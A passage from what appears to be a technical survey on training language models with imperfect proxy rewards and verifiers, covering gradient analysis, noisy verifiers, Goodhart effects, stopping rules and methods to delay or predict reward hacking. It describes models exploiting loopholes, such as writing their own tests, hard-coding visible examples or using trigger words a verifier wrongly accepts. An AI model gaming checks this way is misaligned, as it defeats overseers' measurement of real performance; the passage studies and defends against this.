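The proxy correctly scores output 3 as bad but scores output 1, the best one, slightly below average. Output 1 is so common that this small error outweighs the correct score for output 3 in the weighted sum, so following the ordinary gradient ∇S lowers the true return. A short natural gradient step raises it, because the covariance gives more weight to output 3. The gain is temporary because both methods eventually converge to output 2, where the true return is 0.75, below the initial 0.85.

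In a language model, outputs also share parameters. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policies that describe each output by a vector of features, so that training on one output also changes the scores of similar ones. This adds a term to the weighted sum for every pair of outputs, in proportion to their similarity. Suppose outputs 1 and 2 in the example have similarity k, where 1 means identical, and neither resembles output 3. The sum becomes −0.00086 + 0.00146k, which is positive once k exceeds 0.59, because pushing up output 2 then also pushes up output 1 by enough to outweigh the direct push against output 1.

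When there are many prompts, an output's advantage compares its reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt. A reward model whose scores only separate easy prompts from hard ones could therefore correlate well with the true reward over a whole dataset and still give no useful update direction. A designer who checks a reward model against human scores should collect several outputs for each prompt and compute the covariance within prompts.

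### Verifiers that make random errors

Now suppose that every answer is either right, with a true reward of 1, or wrong, with a true reward of 0. A verifier accepts right answers at its true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong answers at its false-positive rate (FPR). Youden's index Y is the difference between these rates. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, the average score of an answer is FPR + Y × r. Averaging over the policy's answers gives

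S = FPR + Y × J, and therefore ∇S = Y ∇J

This holds for any policy, including a deep network. If Y is positive, the surrogate's gradient has the same direction as the true gradient, however poor the verifier is. If Y is zero, the surrogate's gradient is zero. If Y is negative, it points the opposite way to the true gradient, and every short step along it lowers accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on noisy verifiers, gives the same scaling by Y.

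A weak signal still requires more data. A verifier that rejects 40% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has Y = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so ∇S is 0.3 times as long as ∇J. If the scores are similarly noisy, the system needs roughly 11 times as many answers to estimate the direction as well as with the true reward.

The rule also requires Y to be the same for every prompt. Suppose raising a shared parameter improves accuracy at a rate of 3 on one prompt and reduces it at a rate of 1 on another, so average accuracy rises at a rate of 1. If Y is 0.1 for the first prompt and 0.9 for the second, the surrogate's slope is (0.3 − 0.9)/2 = −0.3. Following the surrogate then lowers average accuracy, even though the verifier is better than chance on both prompts.

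Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how accuracy changes under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the average score of the answers to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation, σ. The average advantage of right answers therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by Y/σ. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then for small steps p changes at a rate of

−η (Y/σ) p²(1−p)²

The factor p²(1−p)² comes from squaring the probabilities, as in the weighted sum above. Every factor except Y is positive, so p falls towards 0 when Y is positive and rises towards 1 when Y is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as Y is above zero, noise changes the speed of learning but not its outcome.

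They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with tests and then flipped the verdict at random. They did five runs of 1,410 updates for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Y | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
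| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose whenever Y was positive, barely changed when Y was zero, and collapsed when Y was slightly negative, which is good evidence for the sign rule. The runs ended while the results were still far apart, so they don't show whether all positive values of Y lead to the same final accuracy. Rad and colleagues leave this question open.

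The two runs with Y = 0.3 differ because of σ. At an accuracy of 12.8%, a verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, and σ is 0.19. One with only false positives accepts 74%, and σ is 0.44. The formula predicts that accuracy initially rises 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives, which fits the measured gains of 3.2 and 1.8 points. The advantage reverses once more than half of the answers are right. (Rad and colleagues link their result to the learning rates they derive for late training, but those favour the verifier with no false negatives.)

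At Y = −0.1, accuracy fell by 12.6 points, much more than the formula suggests. A rough calculation from the starting accuracy gives a fall of about half a point over the whole run. Rad and colleagues mention a possible cause. A worsening model may write longer answers, and the training software scored any answer over the length limit as zero. This could have added false negatives and pushed Y further down.

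A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, the reference policy, can prevent total collapse. But in Rad and colleagues' theory, a policy trained with negative Y still settles at a lower accuracy than the reference policy.

### A grid of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, with 25 combinations of error rates between 0.05 and 0.5. The tasks were short Python problems with three tests each, and the score was the average share of tests passed, minus a penalty for badly formatted answers. The model started at 0.487 and peaked at 0.900 with an accurate verifier. Every combination with Y of at least 0.3 reached 0.86 or more.

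When both error rates were 0.5, Y was zero, yet the score still rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.781. This only appears to contradict the sign rule, because part of the reward was free of noise. An answer without a properly marked code block always received −0.25, regardless of noise in the test results. Early answers often ran out of space before they finished, so the model could gain a lot by learning to produce a complete code block. The penalty was in effect a second surrogate that agreed well with the true score.

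The size of this gain is uncertain because the grid used a single random seed and Plesner and colleagues reported the best checkpoint. In separate runs, they flipped all of a prompt's verdicts at once with probability 0.5. With Y again zero and the penalty still in place, the average peak over four seeds was only 0.599.

The grid also cannot show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. For each prompt, the program made two random choices: whether to turn every pass into a fail, with probability equal to the false-negative rate, and whether to turn every fail into a pass, with probability equal to the false-positive rate. If it made only one of these changes, all the answers got the same score and there was nothing to learn from. If it made both, every verdict was reversed. Swapping the two rates does not change the probability of either outcome. On average, the advantages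 are still Y times their true values, apart from the effect of the formatting penalty.

Training results can differ at the same Y. With 10% of verdicts flipped, Qwen3 8B reached 0.891 when the verdicts on all answers to a prompt were flipped together and 0.864 when each verdict was flipped separately. Y is 0.8 in both cases. Separate flips change the ranking of answers within a group, and GRPO then normalises the scores of that altered group. The 0.864 figure comes from only two seeds, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

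### Errors that depend on the answer

Real verifiers often make the same mistake every time they see the same answer. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the answer, such as a keyword. It calls a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce those answers.

With right and wrong answers, the covariance of the true reward and the verifier's score is p(1−p)Y, even for systematic errors, provided that Y is measured on the policy's current answers. The sign rule therefore still holds for a short natural gradient step. It can fail for the plain gradient. Suppose a model has ten right answers with probability 0.05 each, one common wrong answer with probability 0.4, and ten rare wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. The verifier accepts every right answer, rejects the rare wrong ones and accepts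 the common wrong one 90% of the time. Y is then 0.28, but the weighted sum is −0.001, so following ∇S lowers accuracy. The common wrong answer scores 0.90, just above the average of 0.86, and its high probability does the rest. (If the right answers share parameters, as they probably would in a language model, they reinforce one another and the sum may be positive.)

A positive Y at the start of training also does little to predict where training ends, because the policy can move towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that accept wrong answers containing a particular trigger. When the verifier always accepted answers with the trigger "python", training collapsed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the model no longer exploited the error. One likely reason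 is that a wrong answer that is always accepted gets as much reward as a right one and may be easier to produce. At 50% it gets less reward on average, so the surrogate again favours right answers.

Plesner and colleagues also used language models as verifiers. The model they trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, so a designer who checked only that rate would have missed the problem with the smaller judge.

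Test suites for code also make systematic errors, since a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass it every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in a preregistered experiment. It compared two sets of runs on the same 250 Python tasks with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. One set used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task. Each set had five seeds and 400 updates.

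On new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 percentage points. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The original tests had nevertheless rewarded many faulty programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% contained real bugs. Most of the others failed because the extra tests had problems, such as invalid inputs.

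The false positives seem to have done little damage because their share of the rewards stayed flat during training. For most of the persistent errors, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so the update does not favour the wrong one. The danger comes from groups where every passing program is wrong, which made up about 12% of the groups with any pass.

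Sampling 16 programs per task before training was enough to predict which tasks would leak, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This check takes little compute and is worth running. But the models were small and the runs short, so a stronger model might still learn to seek out such errors. An exploratory analysis found that the models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on new tasks whose tests leaked, though this did not replicate cleanly in two other model families.

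### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues study which outputs gain probability over a whole run, and classify errors in a proxy by their effect on the true return:

| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can end at the bad output |
| A bad output that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful | Training can stall on the bad output |
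| An output gets the wrong score, but one below the initial average | Usually benign | The output does not attract probability |
| A very unlikely output gets the wrong score | Benign | Its low probability limits its influence |
| A mediocre output that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial | Training does not stall on the mediocre output |

The theorem's guarantee for unlikely outputs applies only when the outputs with bad scores have a total probability below a limit, which shrinks exponentially with training time. If the feature vectors have length 1, each extra unit of time divides this limit by about 22,000. A rare trigger can therefore still matter if training continues for long enough.

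In an example of the beneficial case, the best output has a true reward of 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre output has reward 0.8 and probability 0.89, and a bad output has reward −1 and probability 0.10. The expected return is 0.622. Following its gradient, ∇J, raises the best output's score at a rate of 0.0038 and the mediocre output's at 0.158. The best output therefore loses probability to the mediocre one, and the policy gets stuck near a return of 0.8.

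If the proxy gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the best output's score rises at a rate of 0.020 and the other two scores fall, so the best output gains probability from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy can be faster than training on the true reward when outputs have unrelated features, gradients are exact and steps are very small. If the best output starts with probability q, training on the true reward takes a time of at least order q^(−14/13) to get close to the best return, while training on the proxy takes at most order 1/q. The gap grows without limit as q approaches zero, but the guaranteed ratio of the two times grows slowly. Making the best output a million times rarer increases that ratio only about threefold.

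∇J is the best direction for a short step because it gives the largest immediate gain per unit of distance, but the result of a run depends on where the steps lead. In the example, the inner product of ∇J and ∇S is −0.0024, so following the proxy initially lowers the true return. It helps later because it avoids the region where the gradient of J almost vanishes. Under C = 0, a designer would have to reject this beneficial proxy at the first update. Allowing it requires a permitted loss and some reason to believe that training on J would get stuck at the mediocre output.

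The same theory has a practical lesson about partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in the same response. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed. Partial credit is also useful when the model almost never follows both instructions, because the strict reward then provides almost no training signal.

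### Predicting whether a reward model will help

Developers usually rate reward models by ranking accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives its highest score to the output people prefer. This measure counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues propose a version that ignores a mistake if all the rejected outputs score below the average of the language model's own outputs, since those rejected outputs should not gain probability.

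The researchers tested the new measure with four language models of one to three billion parameters and 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of the true reward. The measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to likely outputs did not consistently help. Predictions were much worse when the researchers measured accuracy on a public benchmark instead of the prompts used in training.

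These measures are of some use for choosing between reward models, but they are far too weak to establish the sign of λ. The weighted sum depends on the size of the advantages, which rankings do not show. In the three-output example, the proxy ranks two of the three pairs correctly, yet updating on it lowers the true return. Raising its reward for output 1 from 0.225 to 0.40 would leave the ranking unchanged but make the weighted sum positive, at about 0.0002.

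### Alignment and signal strength

Success conditioning is a simple way to improve a policy. The system generates many outputs, keeps those that succeed and trains the policy to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves an exact formula for what happens when a proxy decides which outputs count as successes:

gain with proxy / gain with true reward = alignment × relative signal strength

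Both gains are measured in true reward. Alignment is the correlation between the true and proxy advantages. Signal strength is the standard deviation of the success rate across actions, divided by the mean success rate. The formula uses the ratio of the proxy's signal strength to that of the true reward.

The formula can be proved directly for a policy that makes a single choice. If the proxy accepts output y with probability s(y), and S is the average acceptance rate, imitating the accepted outputs changes the probability of y from π(y) to π(y)s(y)/S. This changes the true return by exactly Cov(r, s)/S. If the true reward r decides acceptance instead, the change is Var(r)/J. Dividing the first change by the second gives the formula. For policies that make several choices in a row, the formula holds for the average advantage in each state.

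The gain Cov(r, s)/S has the same form as the product of λ and the step length in the smoothness bound. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward, times the standard deviation of the true reward, corresponds to λ, and the proxy's signal strength is the distance the policy moves. There is no curvature term because J is linear in the probabilities when there is a single choice. A proxy can therefore produce a larger gain than the true reward in a single update by producing a longer step, even though it gains less per unit of distance.

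In the three-output example, the alignment is only 0.07, but the proxy's signal is 2.6 times as strong as the true reward's, so using the proxy achieves about 18% of the gain that using the true reward would. The return rises from 0.85 to 0.8575, whereas a short step along the plain gradient would have lowered it.

Russo shows how a proxy can do better than the true reward by counting an outcome as a success only if its return exceeds a threshold. In the example, one of 100 options is chosen at random. One option reliably earns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often earn close to 0 or 1. The table shows a simplified version in which those 99 options are identical. In the first row, an outcome counts as a success with a probability equal to its return, which preserves the true objective.

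| Criterion | Success rate, good option | Success rate, other options | New probability of good option | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | +0.0031 |
| Return above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | +0.0082 |
| Return above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | +0.0028 |
| Return above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | −0.0030 |

A threshold of 0.8 more than doubles the gain, because the good option nearly always passes and the others usually fail. At 0.99, the criterion favours lucky high returns, which the good option rarely produces, so the policy moves away from that option.

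Russo also proves that with the true reward, the relative improvement equals the size of the policy change, measured by the chi-squared divergence (the variance of the ratio of new to old probabilities). A designer can therefore calculate the improvement from how far the policy has moved, without collecting new episodes. This does not work with a proxy. In the table, the policy moves by 0.0062 with the true reward and by 0.0058 with the threshold of 0.99, but the return rises in the first case and falls by almost the same amount in the second.

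## Deciding when to stop following a surrogate

Maximising a proxy can raise the true return now but lower it a hundred updates later, because training changes which outputs the policy produces. We can work out exactly when this happens if training gradually tilts the policy towards outputs with high proxy rewards.

### Where the true return peaks

Let r(y) be the true reward of output y, s(y) its proxy reward and π₀ the starting policy. After tilting by an amount t, the policy is

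π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(t · s(y))

Small natural gradient steps follow this path when each output has its own adjustable score. The tilted policy also maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty with weight 1/t, so a weaker penalty means a larger t.

As t increases, the probability of y changes at a rate of π(y)(s(y) − S), where S is the current average proxy reward. Multiplying by r(y) and adding up gives the rate of change of the true return:

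dJ/dt = Σ π(y) (s(y) − S) r(y) = Cov(r, s)

The covariance is the one under the *current* policy. J rises while it is positive and peaks where it reaches zero. In the earlier example with three outputs, this happens early:

| t | True return | Average proxy reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8500 | 0.250 | 0.0019 |
| 0.5 | 0.8506 | 0.261 | 0.0004 |
| 0.62 | 0.8506 | 0.264 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8503 | 0.276 | −0.0014 |
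| 2 | 0.8468 | 0.319 | −0.0060 |
| Very large | 0.7500 | 0.850 | 0 |

The proxy overrates output 2, which becomes more common as t grows, so this error has a larger effect. The policy has lost its whole gain by about t = 1.2. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the loss.

The true return can have more than one turning point along a path like this, although *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that it has at most one. Suppose four outputs have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and starting probabilities in the ratio 1 : 10⁻² : 10⁻⁸ : 10⁻¹⁸. As t grows, each output in turn has most of the probability. The true return climbs to about 0.98, drops to about 0.02 and climbs again towards 1. A covariance of zero can therefore mark a local peak with higher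 returns beyond it, though a designer would need some reason to expect them.

### Estimating the peak before training

The starting policy's own outputs contain enough information to estimate this curve. The designer scores a sample with both rewards and gives each output the weight

w(y) = exp(t · s(y)) / E₀[exp(t · s)]

where E₀ is the average under π₀. Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the change in true return is the covariance of r and w under the starting policy. Repeating the calculation for several values of t shows where the return should peak, before any training.

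They also derive a formula for the loss from aligning a model to a proxy instead of the true reward, with the same KL penalty. It simplifies to

loss = Cov₀(r, w_true − w_proxy)

where w_true uses r in place of s. If the proxy overrates an output by e, its weight gains a factor of exp(t · e) before rescaling, so small errors matter much more when the penalty is weak. An error that is the same for every output cancels out.

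The loss can never exceed the range of the true reward. Paes and colleagues describe it as growing exponentially as the proxy's error grows or the penalty shrinks, but this is true of the weights. In the three-output example, the loss is 0.024 at t = 1, 0.039 at t = 2 and 0.143 at t = 10, and it levels off at 0.15.

In their experiments on summarisation and safety, with models of one and seven billion parameters, estimates of the reward gain usually settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt. Convergence was slower with weak penalties, and a short calculation shows why. If the proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, n weighted samples give only about as precise an estimate as n · exp(−t²σ²) unweighted ones. A thousand weighted samples are then equivalent to about 368 unweighted ones at tσ = 1 and 18 at tσ = 2. The method therefore works worst under heavy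 optimisation, where the true return is most likely to have fallen.

The experiments used the same reward for training and evaluation, so they did not test the proxy-loss formula. The formula also assumes that training finds the best policy for a given penalty, and Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and a third common method all fell well short of this. A real run may therefore peak somewhere else. (An implementer should also note that the printed estimator swaps the two rewards in one term, which matters only when they differ.)

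In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The calculation is more reliable here because no training takes place, so the policy follows the theory exactly. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample with true scores to find the n at which the expected true reward peaks. It can also tune a softer version that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer. In a test with 60,000 answers, the tuned soft version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50, even though the proxy was wrong only about the top 5%.

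### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. For problems with finitely many states and actions, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true return often rises and then falls as a policy maximises a proxy reward.

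They describe a policy by a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The return is each frequency times its reward, added up:

J = ⟨η, R⟩

J is linear in η, so its slope is constant along any straight line in η, and the smoothness constant drops out. The shape of the set of possible policies takes its place. For example, frequencies cannot be negative, and a policy can act in a state only as often as it gets there. The possible lists η form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies.

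Steepest ascent on the proxy starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually it hits a face, perhaps because the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It can then only move along the face, so the path bends away from the proxy's direction. At each further face, the angle between the path and the proxy's direction grows or stays the same, so the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. The true return changes at a constant rate between bends, so it can switch from rising to falling only at a bend. A switch becomes more likely as the path turns further from the proxy's direction.

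### The stopping rule

Let θ be the angle between the true and proxy rewards, after removing any parts that no choice of policy can affect, such as a constant added to every reward. If a move makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most θ + φ. The true return cannot fall if this is 90° or less, so any move within 90° − θ of the proxy is safe. As a formula, the condition is

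proxy gain / distance moved ≥ sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖

The designer stops before the first update that fails this test. Given θ, the test needs no true rewards, because it involves only the proxy and the policy. When a move fails, at least one reward within θ of the proxy would fall, so no rule that knows only θ can safely allow it. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its Corollary 1 has it right.)

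In the three-output example, θ is 60.6°, so moves within 29.4° of the proxy are safe. The tilted policy starts at 25.0° to the proxy and reaches 29.4° at t = 0.62, exactly where the true return peaks. The two points coincide because three probabilities that add up to 1 can vary only within a plane, and the path bends directly away from the true reward. With more outputs, the path usually bends partly sideways, so the rule stops too early.

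### How often the return fell, and what stopping cost

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small grid worlds, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one in each pair as the true reward, and blended it with the other to create ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They found the policy for each proxy at a range of optimisation strengths.

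The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, but the number of states had no significant effect. The 19.3% depends heavily on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a language model's return would fall. A real proxy's errors are not random, and optimisation may push the policy towards them.

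The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost a substantial share of the true reward. The table shows the average share lost. Each range covers two ways of varying the optimisation strength.

| Problem | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid worlds | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid worlds with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
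| Grid worlds with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The rule has to guard against a fall in return for every reward within θ of the proxy, so it often stops when the true return would have kept rising. In some cases it did better than full optimisation because it avoided a large fall in true return. The rule makes sense when such a fall would be very harmful, but it is a poor default if the designer can measure the true return during the run.

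### How anyone would know θ

These experiments could use the exact angle θ because the researchers had created both rewards. When θ has to be estimated, overestimating it only makes the rule stop sooner, but underestimating it can remove the protection entirely. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data used to learn the reward, or directly from expert judgements.

If experts score a sample of outputs, the inverse cosine of the correlation between their scores and the proxy is not θ, because the sample contains mostly common outputs, while θ gives every state and action equal weight. In the three-output example, the correlation is 0.07, which would suggest an angle of 86° instead of 60.6°.

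The correlation is still useful with a different measure of distance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it to derive a lower bound on the gain in true reward over a starting policy. For a single choice, the angle argument gives a simple version. The true return is at least as high as it was at the start whenever

rise in average proxy reward / (σ √χ²) ≥ √(1 − correlation²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the starting policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from that policy. In the example this holds up to about t = 1.2, which is where the true return gets back to 0.85. The condition protects the starting return, like the floor discussed earlier, and lets the policy pass the peak.

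Neither method can deal with an error on an output too rare to appear in the sample, and training can make that output common if its proxy reward is high.

Karwowski and colleagues also propose a way to continue the run after the rule triggers a stop, which is to collect more information about the true reward, then resume with a better proxy and a smaller θ. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the proxy keeps improving towards the true reward. It is a sensible way to use a limited number of expert judgements, though they did not test it on a large problem.

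### Measuring the true return during a run

The most direct check is to score a held-out sample with the true reward at regular intervals. The size of the sample depends on how small a fall the designer wants to detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a fall of Δ, the number of prompts needed is about

n = 6.2 V / Δ²

Here V is the variance of the difference between a score from the new policy and one from the old. If each policy is right about half the time and they answer different prompts, V is 0.5. If they answer the same prompts, and one is right and the other wrong on only 10% of them, V is about 0.1.

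| Fall in accuracy | Different prompts, per policy | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,240 | 240 |
| 2 points | 7,730 | 1,540 |
| 1 point | 30,900 | 6,180 |

Using the same prompts is clearly worthwhile. Even then, a check with a few hundred prompts can detect a decline that has built up over many updates, even if each loss was permitted, but not the loss from a typical single update.

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a simple remedy for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. Their program stops a job when its held-out score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint, or saved policy.

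They tested it in a simulator where 60% of the jobs that trained on a reward model eventually declined. With its default settings, the program caught 99.3% of these jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. The size of the typical decline was between 0.10 and 0.30, so noise mattered:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Declining jobs caught | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
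| 0.05 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

Checking every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, whereas checking every 30% saved less than 1%. A rule based on the training loss levelling off detected only 38% of the declining jobs, because the loss levelled off in healthy jobs too.

The false-alarm rates are probably too optimistic, since the simulated healthy jobs kept improving until the end. If the true return levels off instead, any three noisy scores are equally likely to come in any order, so they fall twice in a row one time in six, however small the noise. Over six checks, the chance of stopping is 52%. Stopping a job that has levelled off does little harm, but a stop is poor evidence that the surrogate has become harmful. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing step is a test on real training records.

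### Comparing predicted and actual gains

A designer can sometimes detect trouble before the return falls by checking whether the return has risen as much as expected. If the values used for λ and L are right, the smoothness bounds give a lower and an upper limit on the change in J from each update. The change from one update is usually too small to test, but the designer can add up the limits over, say, fifty updates and compare the totals with the measured gain. If the gain is below the lower total by more than sampling error can explain, an estimate of λ was too high or the value of L was too low.

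The prediction is simpler for a verifier that makes random errors, because its acceptance rate should rise by Y times the rise in accuracy. If Y = 0.6 and acceptance has risen by 6 points, accuracy should have risen by 10. If accuracy has risen by only 4, either the verifier is accepting more wrong answers or the policy has started producing wrong answers that the verifier systematically accepts. Although accuracy is still rising, the designer has good reason to stop and read some of the newly accepted answers. If Y and the acceptance rates are known accurately, detecting this 6-point shortfall takes about 860 prompts per policy, with different prompts for each policy.

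### Going back to an earlier policy

If the return has fallen, the designer can restore an earlier checkpoint, including the optimiser's running averages. Otherwise, the current averages would keep moving the policy in the old direction. As with backtracking, this does not undo the harm from using the worse policy in the meantime.

The designer needs a fresh sample to estimate the return of the highest-scoring checkpoint, because the best score among ten equally good checkpoints, each with a standard error of 1.3 points, overstates the true return by about 2 points on average. Going back to that checkpoint doesn't fix the surrogate, so resuming with the same settings will probably lead to the same fall in return. The designer needs to change something first, for example by correcting the reward or following ∇J for a while.

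### Restricting gradients to trusted directions

Another approach is to keep the policy away from the shortcut. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) begin with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. They find the main directions in which this training changes the output side of each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they project every gradient onto the top 1, 5 or 10 of these directions, giving more weight to the stronger ones.

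The idea came from comparing the main direction of change at updates 20 and 80. Their similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run. In a run where the model exploited a loophole, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity was below 0.1 in some layers.

They then trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 maths problems with a loophole planted in the prompts, and measured the true reward on 1,498 held-out problems without the loophole.

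| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Best existing method tested | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The difference from ordinary training is far too large to be noise. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences between 1, 5 and 10 directions could be noise.

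The projection delays hacking but may not prevent it. With one direction, the model did not reach the hacking level of ordinary training within 400 updates, but Deng and colleagues describe the runs with 5 and 10 directions as free of hacking only until update 200. Judging roughly from the batch settings, two passes take about 190 updates, so the table ends just before those runs may have started to decline.

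The method also doesn't check the sign of λ. A projected gradient still raises the surrogate, at least for a short step, but it can move either way along a trusted direction, so it can undo the clean training. The method had clean supervised data that the competing methods lacked, and the paper is a preliminary study of one model and one loophole.

### Predicting when hacking will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a run starts, when a model will begin to exploit a known loophole on a large scale. They define onset as the first update at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. Their data come from 325 runs on programming problems, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs the loophole let the model write its own tests, and in the rest it let the model pass by hard-coding the visible examples.

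For each prompt, the simulator tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, not the network's weights. At each step, it draws outputs from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt using effects learned from real runs. A successful hack on one problem can therefore make hacks on other problems more likely.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and predicted the onset for eight training set-ups of the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. Excluding one set-up where both errors were zero, probably because hacking never took over within the run, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The training runs used for fitting took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49.

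The simulator is accurate enough to compare set-ups. The researchers used it to choose four orderings of the training problems, and in real runs hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. Starting with the easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did. Sampling more answers per problem also made hacking begin earlier. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach the onset sooner.

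The simulator is less useful for deciding when to stop. A cautious designer wants to know how early the onset of hacking might come, but for the earliest fifth of runs the simulator was hardly better than five real runs, with an error score of 0.079 against 0.083. The onset, when half of the outputs are hacks, also may not coincide with the peak in true return. Accuracy can start to fall long before the onset if hacks replace correct answers faster than the model learns to solve new problems. Part of a rise in hacking may also involve no loss of accuracy, because Deng and colleagues count some working programs as hacks if they come with deliberately weak tests.

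The method also needs a detector for the hack and earlier runs on the same pool of problems. It cannot predict when a hack that nobody has thought to look for will start, and only measuring the true return could reveal such a hack.
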